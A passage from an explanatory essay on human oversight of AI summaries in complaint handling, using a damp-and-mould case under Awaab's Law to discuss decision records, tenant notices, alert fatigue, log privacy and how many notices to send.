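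The omission could have legal consequences. Since October 2025, Awaab's Law, named after a two-year-old boy who died following exposure to mould, has required social landlords in England to deal with emergency hazards within 24 hours and investigate other significant damp and mould within ten working days. The danger depends partly on who lives in the home, so an otherwise routine repair could have a legal deadline if a child there has asthma. The landlord may have missed that deadline without any of its staff knowing it applied.

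The log of this complaint could be flawless, with the email, the summary, the suggested rating and the officer's approval all recorded with exact times. An auditor who compared the email with the summary six months later would easily see the missing sentence. But when the officer approved the rating, she didn't know that she was deciding how long a child with asthma would sleep in a mouldy room. The tenant had no reason to object to the rating because she didn't know that anyone had rated her complaint.

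The earliest chance to catch the omission was the most valuable. If the landlord had sent the tenant the summary on day 1, she could have corrected it before it affected anything else. A case handler who noticed the asthma on day 30 could still have improved the offer, but the family would already have waited a month.

### A sample record entry

The landlord could have made this entry on day 1 if the officer had read the email before she saw the software's suggestion.

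| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision point | Urgency |
| What it settles | How soon a surveyor visits |
| Officer's note before seeing the AI's output | Damp in a bedroom where a child with asthma sleeps. Wants it repaired and the missed visits explained. |
| What the AI did | Summarised the email and suggested "routine". The summary omitted the asthma. |
| Decision and reason | Urgent, because the tenant writes that "my daughter's asthma has been bad again" |
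| What the officer read | The full email, then the summary |
| Decided by | P. Nair, complaints team, 3 February, 14:10 |
| What we told the tenant | The rating, the reason and how to object, by email on 3 February |

Software can fill in the time, the suggested rating and the documents the officer opened. It can also keep the prompt and the model version in the log, so that auditors can find them and case handlers don't have to scroll past them. The officer only has to write the note and the reason, and should write the note first to avoid anchoring on the suggested rating.

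The tenant needs much less than this. Her notice could read: "We are treating your complaint as urgent because your daughter has asthma and sleeps in the damp room. Software summarised your email, and P. Nair read the email itself. If we have missed something, reply to this message."

Explaining the reason for a decision helps the tenant more than mentioning the software. Suppose the officer had missed the asthma too, and the notice had read, "We are treating this as routine because nobody's health appears to be at risk." She would have seen the mistake immediately, even if she knew nothing about AI. A notice that said only "We may use AI to help handle your complaint" would have been true but wouldn't have helped her. Offices should still disclose what the AI did, so that people know which kinds of mistake to look for and can ask for a person.

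### What records and notices cost

People stop reading notices when they get too many. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child, and almost all of them missed the clause. A complainant has more reason to read a letter about her own home than a student has to read a website's terms, but she may ignore the sixth message if the first five told her nothing useful.

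Staff learn to click through prompts. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts from prescribing software. Some of those overrides were reasonable, because many alerts were irrelevant to the patient. If a complaints system showed staff the prompt "Have you read the source record?" 70 times a morning, they would probably tick the box each time without reading. An auditor might then take the ticks in the log as evidence that someone had read 70 records. It is better to prompt staff rarely, and to require an answer they can give only after reading the record.

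Full logs also create a privacy problem. If the log keeps every input, it holds a second copy of the email, including the daughter's medical history. Other complaints might contain a neighbour's criminal record or an allegation against a member of staff. The office can reduce the risk by limiting who can open the log and by storing a link to the email instead of a copy, as long as it keeps the original unchanged. It also has to delete the log at some point, but if it does so before the time for a review or court challenge has passed, the complainant may lose the best evidence of what went wrong. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman ties its logs to its general retention schedule, which at least means that individual staff don't choose when to delete them.

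Record entries also take time. The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54%, according to Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025*. If its staff spent three minutes on each of five entries per complaint, they would need about 870 hours a year, or roughly half of one full-time job. The Financial Ombudsman Service, with 214,600 complaints, would need about 53,650 hours, or more than 30 full-time jobs. Cutting the entries from five to two would save three-fifths of that time. The three minutes per entry is an invented figure, so an office would have to measure its own.

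### How few visible points would be enough

How many decision points to show depends on the audience. The log can cover every step, because nobody has to read it until something goes wrong. The case handler should know about each decision point she is responsible for. In the damp complaint, these are the urgency rating, the remedy, and the closure unless the system assigns it to someone else. The tenant probably needs only two notices.

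The first notice should come at the start and tell the complainant what the office thinks she is complaining about, how urgent it considers the complaint and why. She can then see the summary and the rating while she can still change them. The second should come before the office closes the complaint and give the proposed outcome, the facts behind it and a deadline for objecting. Each notice should also tell her how to get the record of the other decision points, since she can't ask for entries she doesn't know exist.

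A calculation with invented numbers shows why five notices could be worse than two. Suppose the tenant reads two notices carefully and has a 50% chance of spotting the omission in each. Her chance of spotting it at least once is 75% (1 − 0.5²). Now suppose the office sends a notice at all five decision points, and she skims them, with a 15% chance of spotting the omission in each. Her chance of spotting it at least once falls to about 56% (1 − 0.85⁵). Five notices would match two only if she had about a 24% chance with each.

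The calculation treats each notice as an independent chance to catch an omission, but someone who overlooks an omission once will often overlook it again, so both totals are probably too high. It also ignores timing, which favours the early notice. An office can replace the invented figures with its own by sending different numbers of notices to similar groups of complainants and counting the useful corrections each group returns.

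Two notices won't suit every complaint. If a gas supplier has swapped two digits in a meter reading, a single message with the corrected bill is enough. In a harassment case, the employer should also check with the worker before it merges her complaint with another or drops one of her allegations, because either step could change what it investigates. If nobody replies to the two notices, a person should check that they reached the right address before the software closes the complaint.
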